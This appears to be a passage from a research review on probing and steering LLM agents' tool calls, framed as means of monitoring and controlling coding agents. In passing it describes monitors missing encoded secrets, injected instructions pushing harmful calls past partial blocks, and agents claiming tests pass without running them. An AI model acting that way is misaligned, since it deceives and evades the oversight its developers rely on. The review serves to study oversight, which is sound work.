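A reference solution may use a calculator for a sum that a strong model can do unaided. Cheng and colleagues therefore judged whether a tool was needed separately for each model. They gave the model each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if it got the answer wrong at least once. Because one wrong answer is enough, more attempts increase the share of questions counted as needing a tool. On arithmetic, that share averaged 26.2% with five attempts and 34.7% with fifteen.

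Four Qwen and Llama models with access to a calculator or a search tool sometimes called it when they didn't need it, or failed to call it when they did. They made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of 4,000 arithmetic problems and on 30.8% to 41.8% of 817 factual questions. The type of error varied between models. Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to call it when needed on 39.0%.

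Probes could predict the model's action from most layers and token positions. They could also predict whether a tool was needed, though less reliably for factual questions than for arithmetic. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles at the last token in the late layers, where the model is about to produce its output. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between them at the final layer was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions, where 0 means a right angle.

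In most cases where the model chose wrongly, the need probe was right. Such errors occurred even when the probe was very confident. Cheng and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap".

"Knowing" may be too strong a word. A sum's difficulty tends to show in the length or form of the expression, so a probe could learn to predict failure from those features even if the model never uses them to decide whether to call a tool. The right angle doesn't settle the question, because probes that perform equally well can have different directions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about need is only correlational.

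They do have causal evidence about action. They took cases where the model had chosen wrongly and pushed its hidden state along the action probe's direction. After trying several strengths, they corrected these shares of the errors:

| Task and model | Unnecessary calls suppressed | Necessary calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-8B | 94.5% | 100.0% |
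| Factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Factual questions, Qwen3-8B | 97.0% | 66.2% |

These rates are far higher than those of Esakkiraja and colleagues, but every case began as an error, so any flip counted as a correction. The figures don't measure how many correct decisions the same push would turn into errors.

A second remedy used the need probe without steering. When the probe predicted that a tool was necessary, the researchers forced the model to begin a call, and otherwise they blocked the call. This cut Qwen3-8B's wrong choices from 41.6% to 9.4% on held-out arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. The test covered every case, so these rates include any correct decisions that the remedy turned into wrong ones.

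Asking the models whether they needed a tool worked badly. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every factual question, and asking first changed Qwen3-8B's tool use on almost half the arithmetic problems. Hidden states were therefore more useful than the models' own reports for predicting whether they needed a tool.

### Wrong calls, and links between calls

Other probes are trained to detect mistakes in the call itself. Healy and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the last layer of three models in an early study, *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*. Yeats and colleagues extended the approach to 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, testing each on 750 BFCL tasks. Their probe reads the model's state at the end of the finished call.

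The results exclude the least accurate models. Most probes on the remaining models had an AUROC above 0.80, and the middle and late layers usually worked better than the last layer. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with around 8 billion parameters.

The false alarm rates are less encouraging. When set to catch 90% of the wrong calls, probes in the later layers of the largest models also flagged about 34% of the correct ones, and probes on the smaller models flagged 50% to 60%. Llama-3.3-70B made errors on about 10.5% of the tasks, so in 1,000 of its calls, such a probe would catch about 95 errors and raise about 300 false alarms.

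The probes also seemed to generalise to other kinds of error. Many of those trained to detect wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors had an AUROC above 0.75 on unnecessary calls, invented names and type errors. Yeats and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes learn something general about incorrect calls.

A simpler explanation is that a probe could score well, and transfer to new kinds of error, largely by detecting the programming language. For Llama-3.3-70B, 150 of the 750 tasks were in Java or JavaScript, but they produced 54 of the 79 errors. A rule that flagged all of these tasks, without looking at the model or the call, would have an AUROC of about 0.77. Testing the probe on Python tasks alone would help separate the two explanations.

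Further training can also affect how well probes work. Probes had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes-3, which starts from the same base model and has extra training in tool use. The two models make different errors (the Llama model got the type of an argument wrong in 37% of tasks), so these scores aren't directly comparable. Even so, developers should probably retest a probe whenever they update the model.

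Sun and Kazakov trained a probe on a model's hidden states to detect when one tool call depends on another, as when a later call uses a customer ID that an earlier call returned. With Qwen3-32B acting as a retail customer-service agent, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.869 on 1,129 pairs of calls. A classifier given only the order of the calls reached 0.792, and one also given tool names and text overlap reached 0.830. The hidden states therefore added information, but the probe's AUROC was only 0.039 higher than that of the better classifier.

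For indirect links, in which one call affects another through a third, the AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.823 using only the order of the calls. The advantage disappeared on a benchmark where the model writes its whole plan at once, because the order of the calls there already reveals most of the links.

The probe seems to track which calls are linked rather than the values passed between them. Emptying one tool's result changed the probe's reading, but replacing one ID with another made no detectable difference. Patching hidden states from one run into another shifted the reading slightly, by at most 0.016, and never changed the agent's next call.

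Links like these matter for security, since a supervisor would want to know if the agent was about to upload the contents of a secret file. But Sun and Kazakov label a link when text from one call's output reappears in another call's arguments, and a harness can check for that directly. A probe would be more valuable if it could detect a secret that the agent had encoded or paraphrased first. The labels leave out such cases, so the experiment can't show whether a probe would detect them.

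### Forcing the call early

*SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) also predicts tool calls, but it uses only the model's output and aims to make agents faster. When the model starts to reason, the system starts a second copy of the same generation and forces it to write a tool call immediately. If confidence in this guess is high enough, the system runs the tool while the main copy is still reasoning. It uses the result only if the main copy later makes exactly the same call.

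This method requires control over how the model's output begins and access to its token probabilities, but not to its hidden states. On Qwen3-32B, each early guess takes about 0.35 seconds of computation, much more than a linear probe takes.

When forced to name a tool at the start, Qwen3-32B named the right one between 74.6% and 99.6% of the time on five benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks offer little choice of tool. On HotpotQA, where accuracy was highest, the agent searches Wikipedia, and on GAIA, where accuracy was 98.3%, it searches the web or opens pages. Because the method takes a tool call as given, it predicts which tool the model will use but not whether it will use one.

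The arguments were much harder to predict than the choice of tool. On GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches, the decision to search could usually be predicted long before the exact query. The arguments matched exactly only 7.6% of the time at the start of the reasoning, 61.0% when 80% of it was complete, and 97.5% at its end.

Bai and colleagues also had a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, read the same text and predict the call. On tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, it predicted the exact call 59% of the time, while the running model predicted its own call 79% of the time. A stronger or specially trained reader might close this gap.

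On GAIA, the model gave the tool name an average probability of 0.90 when the guess was right and 0.46 when it was wrong, so its confidence helped distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. On tau2-bench with reasoning off, the probability was about 0.98 in both cases. The system runs only read-only tools early, because wrongly running a write tool could cause damage. A supervisor could avoid that risk by inspecting the guess without running it.

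### Reading a coding agent's next command

A coding agent's supervisor needs to know what a `bash` command will do, but the GAIA results suggest that the exact command may not exist until the reasoning is nearly finished. Oversight doesn't require the exact wording, though. An agent may have decided to delete something before it has chosen which path to delete, and a probe for deletion could warn the supervisor at that point. None of these experiments tested such a probe, because none labelled shell commands by their effects.

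A more immediate use for the tool-need probes could be to flag when an agent is about to push code without running the tests. A text monitor that judges only the calls an agent makes could easily miss a skipped one. The developer would need labels from coding work, since the results on BFCL give little reason to trust a probe trained on other tasks. A harness could also refuse any push that does not follow a successful test run. The probe would be more useful where no fixed rule determines which check is needed, such as when an agent should read a configuration file before changing code that depends on it.

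A forced early call has a practical advantage over a probe's score because it produces a command that existing permission rules can check. If that command is `rm -rf build`, the harness can apply the same rule it would apply to the final command. But while the arguments are still likely to change, a harmless early command is weak evidence that the final one will be harmless.

Once the model has written the command, a probe is most likely to catch an error that a text monitor misses when a value is plausible but wrong, such as a command that deletes `src` when the task was to clear `build`. The probes of Yeats and colleagues come closest to this case because they cover wrong values and read the finished call. They still need to be compared with a text classifier. Wu and colleagues made such a comparison for tool names, using a sentence encoder.

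## Experiments that switch tool calling on or off

A probe can only detect that a coding agent is about to call a tool. To stop the call, the harness can block it, or steering can make the model write something else. Several groups have tried steering the simplest part of action selection, whether to call any tool at all.

The most detailed of these studies is *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* by Gong, Han and colleagues, who looked for where inside the model the decision to call a tool forms.

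### One verb and one vector

Gong and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical prompts that led to different decisions. They gave Qwen3-8B a `write_file` tool and a programming task, and changed only the first word of the request. The model called the tool when asked to "save" a function body in a file, but answered in text when asked to "explore" the same function body. They used five verbs that ask for action (add, build, complete, save and write) and five that ask for analysis (discuss, explore, inspect, review and study). They made 500 pairs, 300 for building the intervention and 200 for testing it. They kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision, so the results apply to clear-cut cases.

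The main analysis ran the model with reasoning turned off. In that mode, when the model calls a tool in these pairs, its first output token is a special marker, so that token shows whether it chose to make a call. This setup leaves out models that reason before they act.

To locate the decision, the researchers copied hidden states from the action prompt into the analysis prompt, one layer and one position at a time. In early layers, copying the state at the verb had an effect. In later layers, the effect moved to the last prompt token, where copying the layer-24 state produced a tool call on every held-out pair. A linear probe could separate the two kinds of request as early as layer 1, but there it may have been detecting little more than the verb.

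They then averaged the difference between the two hidden states at layer 24 over the 300 training pairs:

μ = mean of (h_action − h_analysis)

They call μ the tool-call vector. Adding it to the hidden state for an analysis prompt should cause a call, and subtracting it from the state for an action prompt should prevent one. Two ratios measure how well this works:

sufficiency = (z_analysis+μ − z_analysis) / (z_action − z_analysis)

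necessity = (z_action − z_action−μ) / (z_action − z_analysis)

Here z is the average raw score, or logit, that the model gives the call marker. The denominator is the gap between the scores for analysis prompts (25.11) and action prompts (32.28) without intervention. Adding the vector raised the analysis score to 32.50, a sufficiency of 1.03. Subtracting it lowered the action score to 24.80, a necessity of 1.04. Every held-out decision flipped in both directions.

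The name "necessity" overstates what the second ratio measures, because a large enough push away from calling would score well even if the model normally decided some other way. In a more convincing test, the researchers replaced the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in layers 20 to 23 of the analysis prompts with those from the action prompts, which raised the call rate from 3% to 95%. They then restored a single number, the hidden state's original position along μ at layer 24, and the call rate fell to 0%. When they restored everything except that number, the rate was 99.5%. For these prompts, at least, the decision seems to pass through this direction.

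### A default to call, which some requests suppress

Gong and colleagues argue that the standing prompt makes the model call a tool by default, and that verbs such as "discuss" suppress this default, rather than verbs such as "write" triggering the call. They tested this by removing parts of the prompt and measuring the average probability of a call, using vague verbs such as "handle" and "process" as a neutral comparison.

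| Parts of the standing prompt | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool description and call format | 85% | 0.4% |
| Role and call format | 95% | 41% |
| Role and tool description | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Call format only | 100% | 99.5% |

The call format is the text that tells the model how to write a call. With that text alone, the model almost always began a call. The tool description made the model more sensitive to the wording of the request. The third row may undercount attempts to use the tool, since a model that has not been shown the marker might try to use it in some other form, which the test would not count.

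The default also needs a task to act on. Greetings and unrelated questions never produced a call as the model's top choice.

The researchers looked for the suppression with transcoders, networks that approximate a feed-forward block as a sum of features, much as a sparse autoencoder does for a hidden state. In layers 20 to 23, the features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the gap between the two kinds of prompt as the features more active on action prompts. Switching off five of the strongest suppressing features, out of 655,360, raised the rate of tool calls on analysis prompts from 3% to 25.5%. Switching off five random suppressing features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. This is causal evidence for suppression, but three quarters of the analysis prompts still produced no call, so most of the mechanism lies outside those five features.

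Whether a verb suppresses tool calls depends on the tool. When requests used the verb "review", the model called `write_file` 4% of the time if it had that tool, and called a tool for submitting reviews 100% of the time if it had that one instead. The model seems to respond to whether the tool fits the request, which is different from whether using the tool would be safe.

### The same vector in long runs

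The tool-call vector worked almost as well on matched requests for web search, database queries and email. After the researchers rescaled it for each domain, it switched the decision in both directions on every test pair, while a random vector of the same length switched none.

Steering was harder in long agent runs. Gong and colleagues tested the vector from the coding prompts, at its original strength, on decision points from tau2-bench runs in telecom customer service, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector from Qwen3-8B's hidden state stopped only 36.7% of the calls the model would otherwise have made, compared with 100% in the matched pairs. Adding it induced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have written text. A random vector of the same length stopped 1.5% of calls and induced none, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

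Oversight mostly needs to block calls, but steering this model was less effective at blocking calls than at triggering them. Subtracting the vector lowered the marker's score by 5.55 on average, about three quarters of the drop in the matched pairs, but stopped far fewer calls than it did there. The marker's score was probably further above the alternatives to begin with.

The pattern did not hold for every model:

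| Model | Calls blocked | Calls induced | Calls blocked by a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% | 17.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 92.0% | 0.5% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 45.0% | 2.0% |

Blocking was the stronger direction in four of the seven. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers built the Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral vectors from tau2-bench conversations and tested Mistral and Granite on retail runs. Still, a developer could not assume that a switch tuned on one model would block as well on another.

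Esakkiraja and colleagues also found tool calls harder to block than to induce. At the strongest setting, their success rate was lower for blocking with both models on both benchmarks. Turning reasoning off made Qwen3-4B harder to steer. On When2Call, the success rate fell from 49% to 18% for blocking and from 62% to 29% for inducing. This may be because they steered throughout generation, so a model that reasons first is steered at many more tokens.

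The random control matters more when steering is stronger. In another test, Gong and colleagues used requests that imply a task without commanding it, such as a remark that the user hasn't got round to something. At 1.5 times the normal strength, the steering vector stopped all of Qwen3-8B's calls, while a random vector stopped 16.2%. In Qwen3.5-9B, a random vector of that strength stopped 73.8%. Much of the steering vector's apparent control over that model could therefore come from the disturbance that any strong vector causes, whatever its direction.

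All of Gong and colleagues' figures are based only on the first token of each reply. A model that begins with a sentence of explanation can still call a tool later in the reply, so the true blocking rates could be lower.

### Deciding when to push

A coding agent can also fail by not acting, for example when it says the tests should pass but hasn't run them. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in small models. For each input, their Activation Steering Adapter (ASA) pushes the model towards a tool call, pushes it away from one or leaves it alone.

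ASA reads the hidden state at the last prompt token. One classifier sorts the request into maths, code, search or translation, and a probe for that domain estimates the probability p that the request needs a tool. ASA then changes the hidden state once:

h ← h + g α (v_domain + β v_global)

Each of the two vectors is the difference between the average hidden state when a tool is needed and the average when it isn't. One vector uses data from the chosen domain, and the other uses data from all four domains together. The constants α and β set their strength. The gate g is +1 when p is above a threshold, −1 when p is below one minus that threshold, and 0 in between.

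On Qwen2.5-1.5B, ASA raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.18 to 0.50. The published rates correspond to 96 test requests that needed a tool and 96 that did not:

| Method | Needed calls made | Unneeded calls made |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 of 96 | 14 of 96 |
| ASA | 34 of 96 | 5 of 96 |
| ASA without the gate | 35 of 96 | 48 of 96 |
| ASA with a random direction | 10 of 96 | 8 of 96 |
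| Fine-tuning (LoRA, rank 16) | 56 of 96 | 44 of 96 |

The gate accounted for most of the reduction in unneeded calls. Without it, the model called a tool on half the requests that did not need one. The fine-tuned model made more of the needed calls and had a slightly higher F1 score of 0.57, but it also made many unneeded calls.

Even with ASA, the model missed 62 of the 96 needed calls, although a probe at the same layer had separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9996. If the probe is that good, a developer could make better use of it by forcing or forbidding the call marker directly from its score. Steering also lowered the share of calls with a valid format from 100% to 88%, and accuracy in naming the tool from 96% to 74%.

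For oversight, the gate is more useful than the particular vector. Wang and colleagues trained their gate to recognise when a tool is needed, but a developer could train one to recognise unauthorised actions, as Fayyazi and colleagues did. Any protection would then depend on how well the gate recognises such actions.

### What happens when the model does not call

Stopping a call is useful only if the agent can do something sensible instead. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, using five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They prompted the models to begin each step with a heading, such as "Reasoning", "Code", "Search" or "AskUser". They computed the average difference between hidden states at reasoning headings and at tool headings, using 60 examples written by GPT-4o. They then added this difference only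 when a model was about to write a heading, to push the model back towards reasoning.

The first figure in each cell is without steering and the second is with it:

| Model | Code calls per maths problem | Maths accuracy | Searches per question on current facts | Accuracy on current facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.56 | 13.3% → 11.8% | 1.67 → 1.12 | 49% → 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0% → 48.3% | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56% → 45% |
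| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 2.35 → 0.52 | 46.0% → 43.5% | 1.19 → 1.20 | 59% → 47% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76.0% → 65.4% | 1.73 → 1.48 | 62% → 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.82 | 67.5% → 63.2% | 2.08 → 1.90 | 63% → 49% |

In maths, the models stopped making most of their tool calls but, except for Mistral-Small, lost only a few points of accuracy. On questions about current facts, their accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to the need for search, since the models cannot know recent facts from training.

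That explanation does not fit all of the results. Mistral-Nemo lost 12 points of accuracy without making fewer searches. When the researchers instead removed the suppressing direction from the hidden state, every model searched more, yet accuracy fell by 9 to 15 points. Some of the accuracy loss probably comes from interfering with the model at all, whether the change increases or reduces searching.

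The third task gave models vague requests that they could clarify by asking the user. Steering cut Llama-3.1-8B's questions from 3.77 to 1.32 per request, and one score for recovering the missing details fell from 54.8 to 16.3. If the harness offers questions to the user as a tool, a safety switch that suppresses tool calls in general could also suppress the agent's requests for help.

How well the method works also depends on the output format. In a test of Llama-3.1-8B on maths, a vector built from the headings still removed 63.9% of calls when the model wrote its actions as JSON, but a vector built from JSON removed only 15.5% when the model used headings. A developer who changed the format would need to test the switch again.

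In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could tell code headings from reasoning headings perfectly, but steering along the probe's direction left 1.235 tool calls per maths problem, compared with 0.235 when steering along the average difference between the two kinds of heading. The direction that best predicts a call may therefore not be the best one for stopping it.

### A dial for the call rate

The same group later looked for a single direction that would control calls to any tool. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) gave models a search tool, a calculator and Python. To find the direction without labels, they ranked a few thousand questions by the probability that the model would begin with a tool call, then subtracted the average hidden state for the lowest-ranked questions from the average for the highest-ranked. They added this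 direction at one layer, at every token, so the steering continued while the model wrote its answer.

Without steering, the five models called a tool on 7% to 83% of questions. At a steering strength of −2, all five stopped calling tools. At +2, four called a tool on every question and Qwen3-4B did so on 82%. These results are much cleaner than those Gong and colleagues found in long runs, but the tasks were trivia, arithmetic and short puzzles. A model can always answer those in text, even if wrongly, whereas it needs a tool to edit a file.

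The direction also worked on tools that were not used to derive it, including an email tool whose description warned that sending was irreversible. Subtracting the direction cut the probability of starting an email call by a geometric mean factor of about five billion. That test used template requests with email as the only tool, and measured the probability of the first token without running the agent.

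Raising Qwen3-4B's tool-call rate increased its accuracy on obscure factual questions from 29% to 56% with live web search, at about 1.1 searches per question. The intervention mostly did not change which tool the model chose, and that choice is a separate target for steering.

Steering has limits in both directions. At a strength of +3, Qwen3-4B began to write malformed calls, and at high strengths Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b invented tool names. Stronger steering against calls does not always block them better. At layer 27 of Qwen3-4B, a strength of −4 reduced the preference for calling by only about a third as much as −2 did. The method works on reasoning models only when their reasoning is bypassed, so Chen and colleagues leave open how it would perform on an agent that plans in text before each action.

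A single setting may also not suit every part of a job. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B overused the calculator on arithmetic, but on factual questions it skipped needed searches more often than it made unnecessary ones (17.9% against 13.2%). Steering the model toward fewer tool calls would help with the arithmetic and probably make it skip more of the searches it needs.

### What a pause is worth

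A coding agent needs tools for nearly everything it does, so it cannot work while a switch blocks tool calls. The switch would block reading a file or running the tests as well as pushing customer data to a public repository, because all three begin with a tool call. None of these studies labelled calls as harmful or harmless, so their blocking rates do not measure how much harm the switch would prevent.

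A partly effective switch may also stop safe calls and let harmful ones through. A push of fixed strength tends to stop calls that were only slightly more likely than writing text. If an injected instruction has made sending a file much more likely than writing text, that call is among the most likely to go through. In Qwen3-8B's long runs, nearly two thirds of calls still went through, and there is no evidence that they were the safer ones.

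The switch could still be useful as a brief pause. If a separate monitor suspects that the next `git push` is unauthorised, suppressing the call for one turn might lead the agent to explain its plan or ask a question, and a person could then review the response. Esakkiraja and colleagues show that this can happen with an example in which a model asked for the user's state instead of searching for a hair salon. But nobody has measured how often a blocked coding agent asks a useful question or just makes the same call on its next turn.

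The harness can create the same pause more reliably. It can hold every call that the monitor flags and return a request for justification to the agent, which also works with closed models. Steering may help by acting before the model has written the arguments, and it leaves no refusal in the history for the agent to work around. Those benefits would have to outweigh the missed calls and any harm to correct decisions. Checking for that harm needs its own audit.

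Inducing a call may be a better use of steering in some models. When an agent is about to declare a task finished without running the tests, steering it towards a tool call could prompt it to check its work. But the vector does not determine which tool the agent picks, so a developer would want to limit the tools available on that turn to harmless ones, such as those for reading files and running tests in a sandbox.

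## Experiments that redirect the model to a different tool

The tool-call vector in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* changes whether a model calls a tool at all. A supervisor may prefer to keep the agent working but switch it to a safer tool, such as one that reads a folder instead of deleting it. Wu and colleagues tested this substitution in a paper they first posted in May 2026 and later revised. The latest version scores the method more strictly and reports lower success rates.

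### One vector for each tool

In these experiments, the prompt contains a list of tools and a single request, and ends with the opening of a tool call, `{"tool": "`. The model then only has to choose which tool name to write next.

A tool vector is the average hidden state at the last prompt token over two or three requests that clearly need that tool. Building one takes one forward pass per request and no training. For a new request, the model's choice is read as the tool whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the request's hidden state. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

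To steer from tool a to tool b, they add the scaled difference between the two tool vectors:

h ← h + α (m_b − m_a)

Here m_a and m_b are the tool vectors and α is the strength of the intervention, 0.7 in the main experiments. The intervention changes the hidden state once, at the last prompt token, and the model then writes the rest of the call normally.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose each vector has two numbers instead of thousands. The vector for "read" is (1, 0), the vector for "delete" is (0, 1), and the agent's hidden state is (0.2, 1.0). Subtracting the "delete" vector from the "read" vector gives (1, −1), so steering toward "read" at strength 0.7 adds (0.7, −0.7) to the hidden state.

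| | Hidden state | Similarity to "read" | Similarity to "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| After steering | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The reading changes from "delete" to "read". At strength 0.3, the state would be (0.5, 0.7) and the reading would still be "delete". Real models have a similar threshold. In a small sweep of strengths, instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters began to switch most calls at a strength between 0.5 and 0.6.

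Steering may change the cosine similarity without changing the tool call. The researchers calculate the similarity, but the model doesn't use it to pick the next token. It uses its own scores, which may depend on parts of the hidden state that hardly affect the cosine. Finding out whether steering worked therefore requires letting the model write the call.

### How often the call changes

The main test used 15 tools for everyday jobs, such as checking the weather, sending email and translating text. Each tool had three requests, two used to build its tool vector and one held out for testing. Steering each test request towards each of the other 14 tools gave 210 ordered pairs. A switch counted only if the model wrote the target tool's full name.

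| Model | Pairs switched by steering | Pairs where the model named the target without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 118 of 210 (56%) | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 154 of 210 (73%) | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 163 of 210 (78%) | 0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 149 of 210 (71%) | 3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 161 of 210 (77%) | 0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 163 of 210 (78%) | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 153 of 210 (73%) | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 126 of 210 (60%) | 0 |

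The researchers also tried random vectors of the same length on three of these models, and these never led to the target tool in more than three pairs. The switches therefore depend on the vector's direction. Smaller models were harder to steer. Gemma 3 1B switched on 31% of pairs, and the 270-million-parameter version did no better than chance.

The rates depend a good deal on which requests are used for testing. In a rerun on Gemma 3 4B, steering switched 119 pairs when the third request for each tool was held out, 104 when the second was, and 80 when the first was. If both the requests and the tools are treated as samples from a larger population, the 95% intervals extend about 20 points either side of the reported rates.

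The abstract by Wu and colleagues on the ICML 2026 website gives a much higher range, 93% to 100% for models with at least 4 billion parameters. The scoring method can make a difference this large. On the same 210 pairs, checking only the first token of the tool's name would give 81% to 100%.

### Names that begin with the same token

Most of the larger models' failures occur because the edit comes after the last layer has run at that position, so it can change only the scores for the next token. When the model writes the second token, it attends to information from earlier in the network, which the edit did not change. In the stored outputs, the steered and unsteered calls had the same first token in 185 cases, and the rest of the text was identical in 182 of them.

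Four of the 15 tools are `get_weather`, `get_stock_price`, `get_news` and `get_directions`, and their names all start with the token `get`. This rules out two groups of pairs:

- There are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs that go from one `get_` tool to another. Steering can only make the model write `get`, which it was going to write anyway, and it then completes the original name.
- For each of the other 11 tools, steering can make the model write `get`, but the request then determines which of the four names it completes. It can reach at most one of them, so at least three targets are out of reach, or 11 × 3 = 33 pairs.

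Steering therefore cannot switch 45 of the 210 pairs, so it can switch at most 165, or 79%. This limit assumes that models complete the names as these eight did. Steering switched 163 pairs in each of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 14B, almost reaching the limit. In Gemma 3 4B it reached only 72% of the limit, so it must also have failed there for other reasons.

Steering switched more pairs when the tools were renamed so that every name began with a different token. The count rose from 119 to 187 on Gemma 3 4B, from 150 to 188 on Qwen 3 4B and from 125 to 165 on Llama 3.1 8B. When all the tools had labels such as `tool_00` and `tool_01`, steering switched at most 2 of 210 pairs on any of the seven models tested.

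The tool names in a coding agent's harness therefore partly determine what a supervisor can steer. `read_file`, `edit_file` and `bash` begin differently, which makes it easier to steer between them. But `git_status` and `git_push` would probably share a first token, so steering from one to the other at this position would do nothing. A developer could rename them so that their first tokens differ.

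Steering also seems to be harder with long tool lists. In a looser exploratory test on three models, it produced the full target name on every pair with 5 tools, on 58% to 62% of pairs with 50 tools, and on 20% to 25% with 150. Part of the decline may be because more tool names share a first token as the list grows.

### Real APIs and similar tools

The researchers also tried steering on lists of real tools, using new requests that had not gone into the tool vectors. Two lists came from the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The third mixed APIs from five domains of ToolBench, a large collection of real APIs. Each cell shows how many of 30 pairs switched to the full target name:

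| Model | Airline | Retail | ToolBench, mixed domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 19 | 15 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 16 | 6 |

Without steering, or with a random vector, the model named the target in at most one of the 30 pairs. Steering does have an effect, but only two of the nine cells are above 50%.

The ToolBench list has three APIs from each domain, and the names of those three share a first token. In an easier test that reused the example requests, steering moved 25 to 30 of the 30 calls to the right domain but only 8 to 12 to the right API. Picking at random among the three APIs in the right domain would do about as well. A direction built only from domain averages had exactly the same hits and misses. When the source and target were in the same domain, steering switched none of the 30 pairs on any of the three models.

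Shared names are probably the main reason for this, because steering does work between some tools in the same domain. On the airline list, in an earlier run that also reused its example requests, steering switched the model's choice for 52% of pairs of airline-specific tools on Gemma 3 4B and 44% on Qwen 3 4B. This is encouraging for coding agents, whose tools all concern files, commands and repositories.

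Tools that do nearly the same job are a separate problem, because their vectors point in nearly the same direction and the difference between them carries little information. On a list of ten similar sports APIs, steering Gemma 3 4B never worked. In a test of 12 hand-picked pairs with four trials each, steering never turned `send_email` into `send_message` in any of three models. But it turned `book_flight` into `cancel_flight` every time on the Gemma and Qwen models and in two of four trials on Llama. Steering can therefore sometimes switch between tools that have similar wording but very different consequences.

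MetaTool, a benchmark in which each request comes with ten similar tools, gives a better estimate because it has 995 requests. Steering switched 64% to 68% of the calls. The rate was 67% to 84% for the third of pairs with the least similar vectors and 47% to 57% for the third with the most similar.

All of these tests specify both the tool to steer away from and the tool to steer toward. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes this as an isolated swap between two designated tools, and it leaves open how steering would affect calls that were already correct. A supervisor who did not know which tool to steer away from could steer along the target tool's vector minus the average of all the tool vectors. At the last layer, this switched 68% to 80% as many pairs as the normal method.

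### Changing the choice or just the word

Steering could work just by raising the score of the tool's name. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its final hidden state with a fixed vector for that token, called its output direction. Pushing the hidden state along the output direction for `read` raises the score of `read`, whichever tool the model would otherwise have called. If the steering direction did only this, we would learn nothing from it about how the model chooses a tool.

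To test this, Wu and colleagues added different vectors of the same length at eight depths in each of three models. One was the steering direction. Another was the steering direction without the part that lies along the two tools' output directions, rescaled to its original length. They compared these with the target's output direction alone and a random direction. These are the numbers of switched pairs, out of 210, at one middle layer and at the last layer:

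| Model and layer | Steering direction | Output part removed | Output direction alone | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 92 | 93 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 119 | 0 | 136 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 125 | 113 | 45 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 150 | 3 | 165 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 53 | 51 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 125 | 0 | 159 | 2 |

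At the last layer, steering acts directly on the output of the tool's name. Removing the output direction from the steering vector eliminates the effect, and the output direction alone works better than the full vector. In the middle layers, removing it makes little difference and the output direction alone has much less effect, so steering there must change something that later layers use to choose the name.

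The researchers picked these middle layers because the gap between the steering and output directions was largest there, which could exaggerate the result. But when they kept the layers fixed and held out different requests, the steering direction still switched more pairs than the output direction every time. On Gemma 3 4B, for example, it switched 83 and 87 pairs, while the output direction switched 0 and 5.

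A patching test shows that the model partly uses this direction when it chooses a tool without steering. The researchers took two requests that called for different tools and copied the difference between their hidden states from one run into the other. They then copied only the part of that difference along the steering direction. Across five models, at the 29 layers where the full copy had a clear effect, this part alone produced 30% to 84% of that effect. The rest of the difference also mattered, so the choice does not depend on this direction alone. Chen and colleagues could suppress tool calls by steering at headings even though the hidden states at tool-use steps did not line up consistently with their vector, so steering can work without that alignment.

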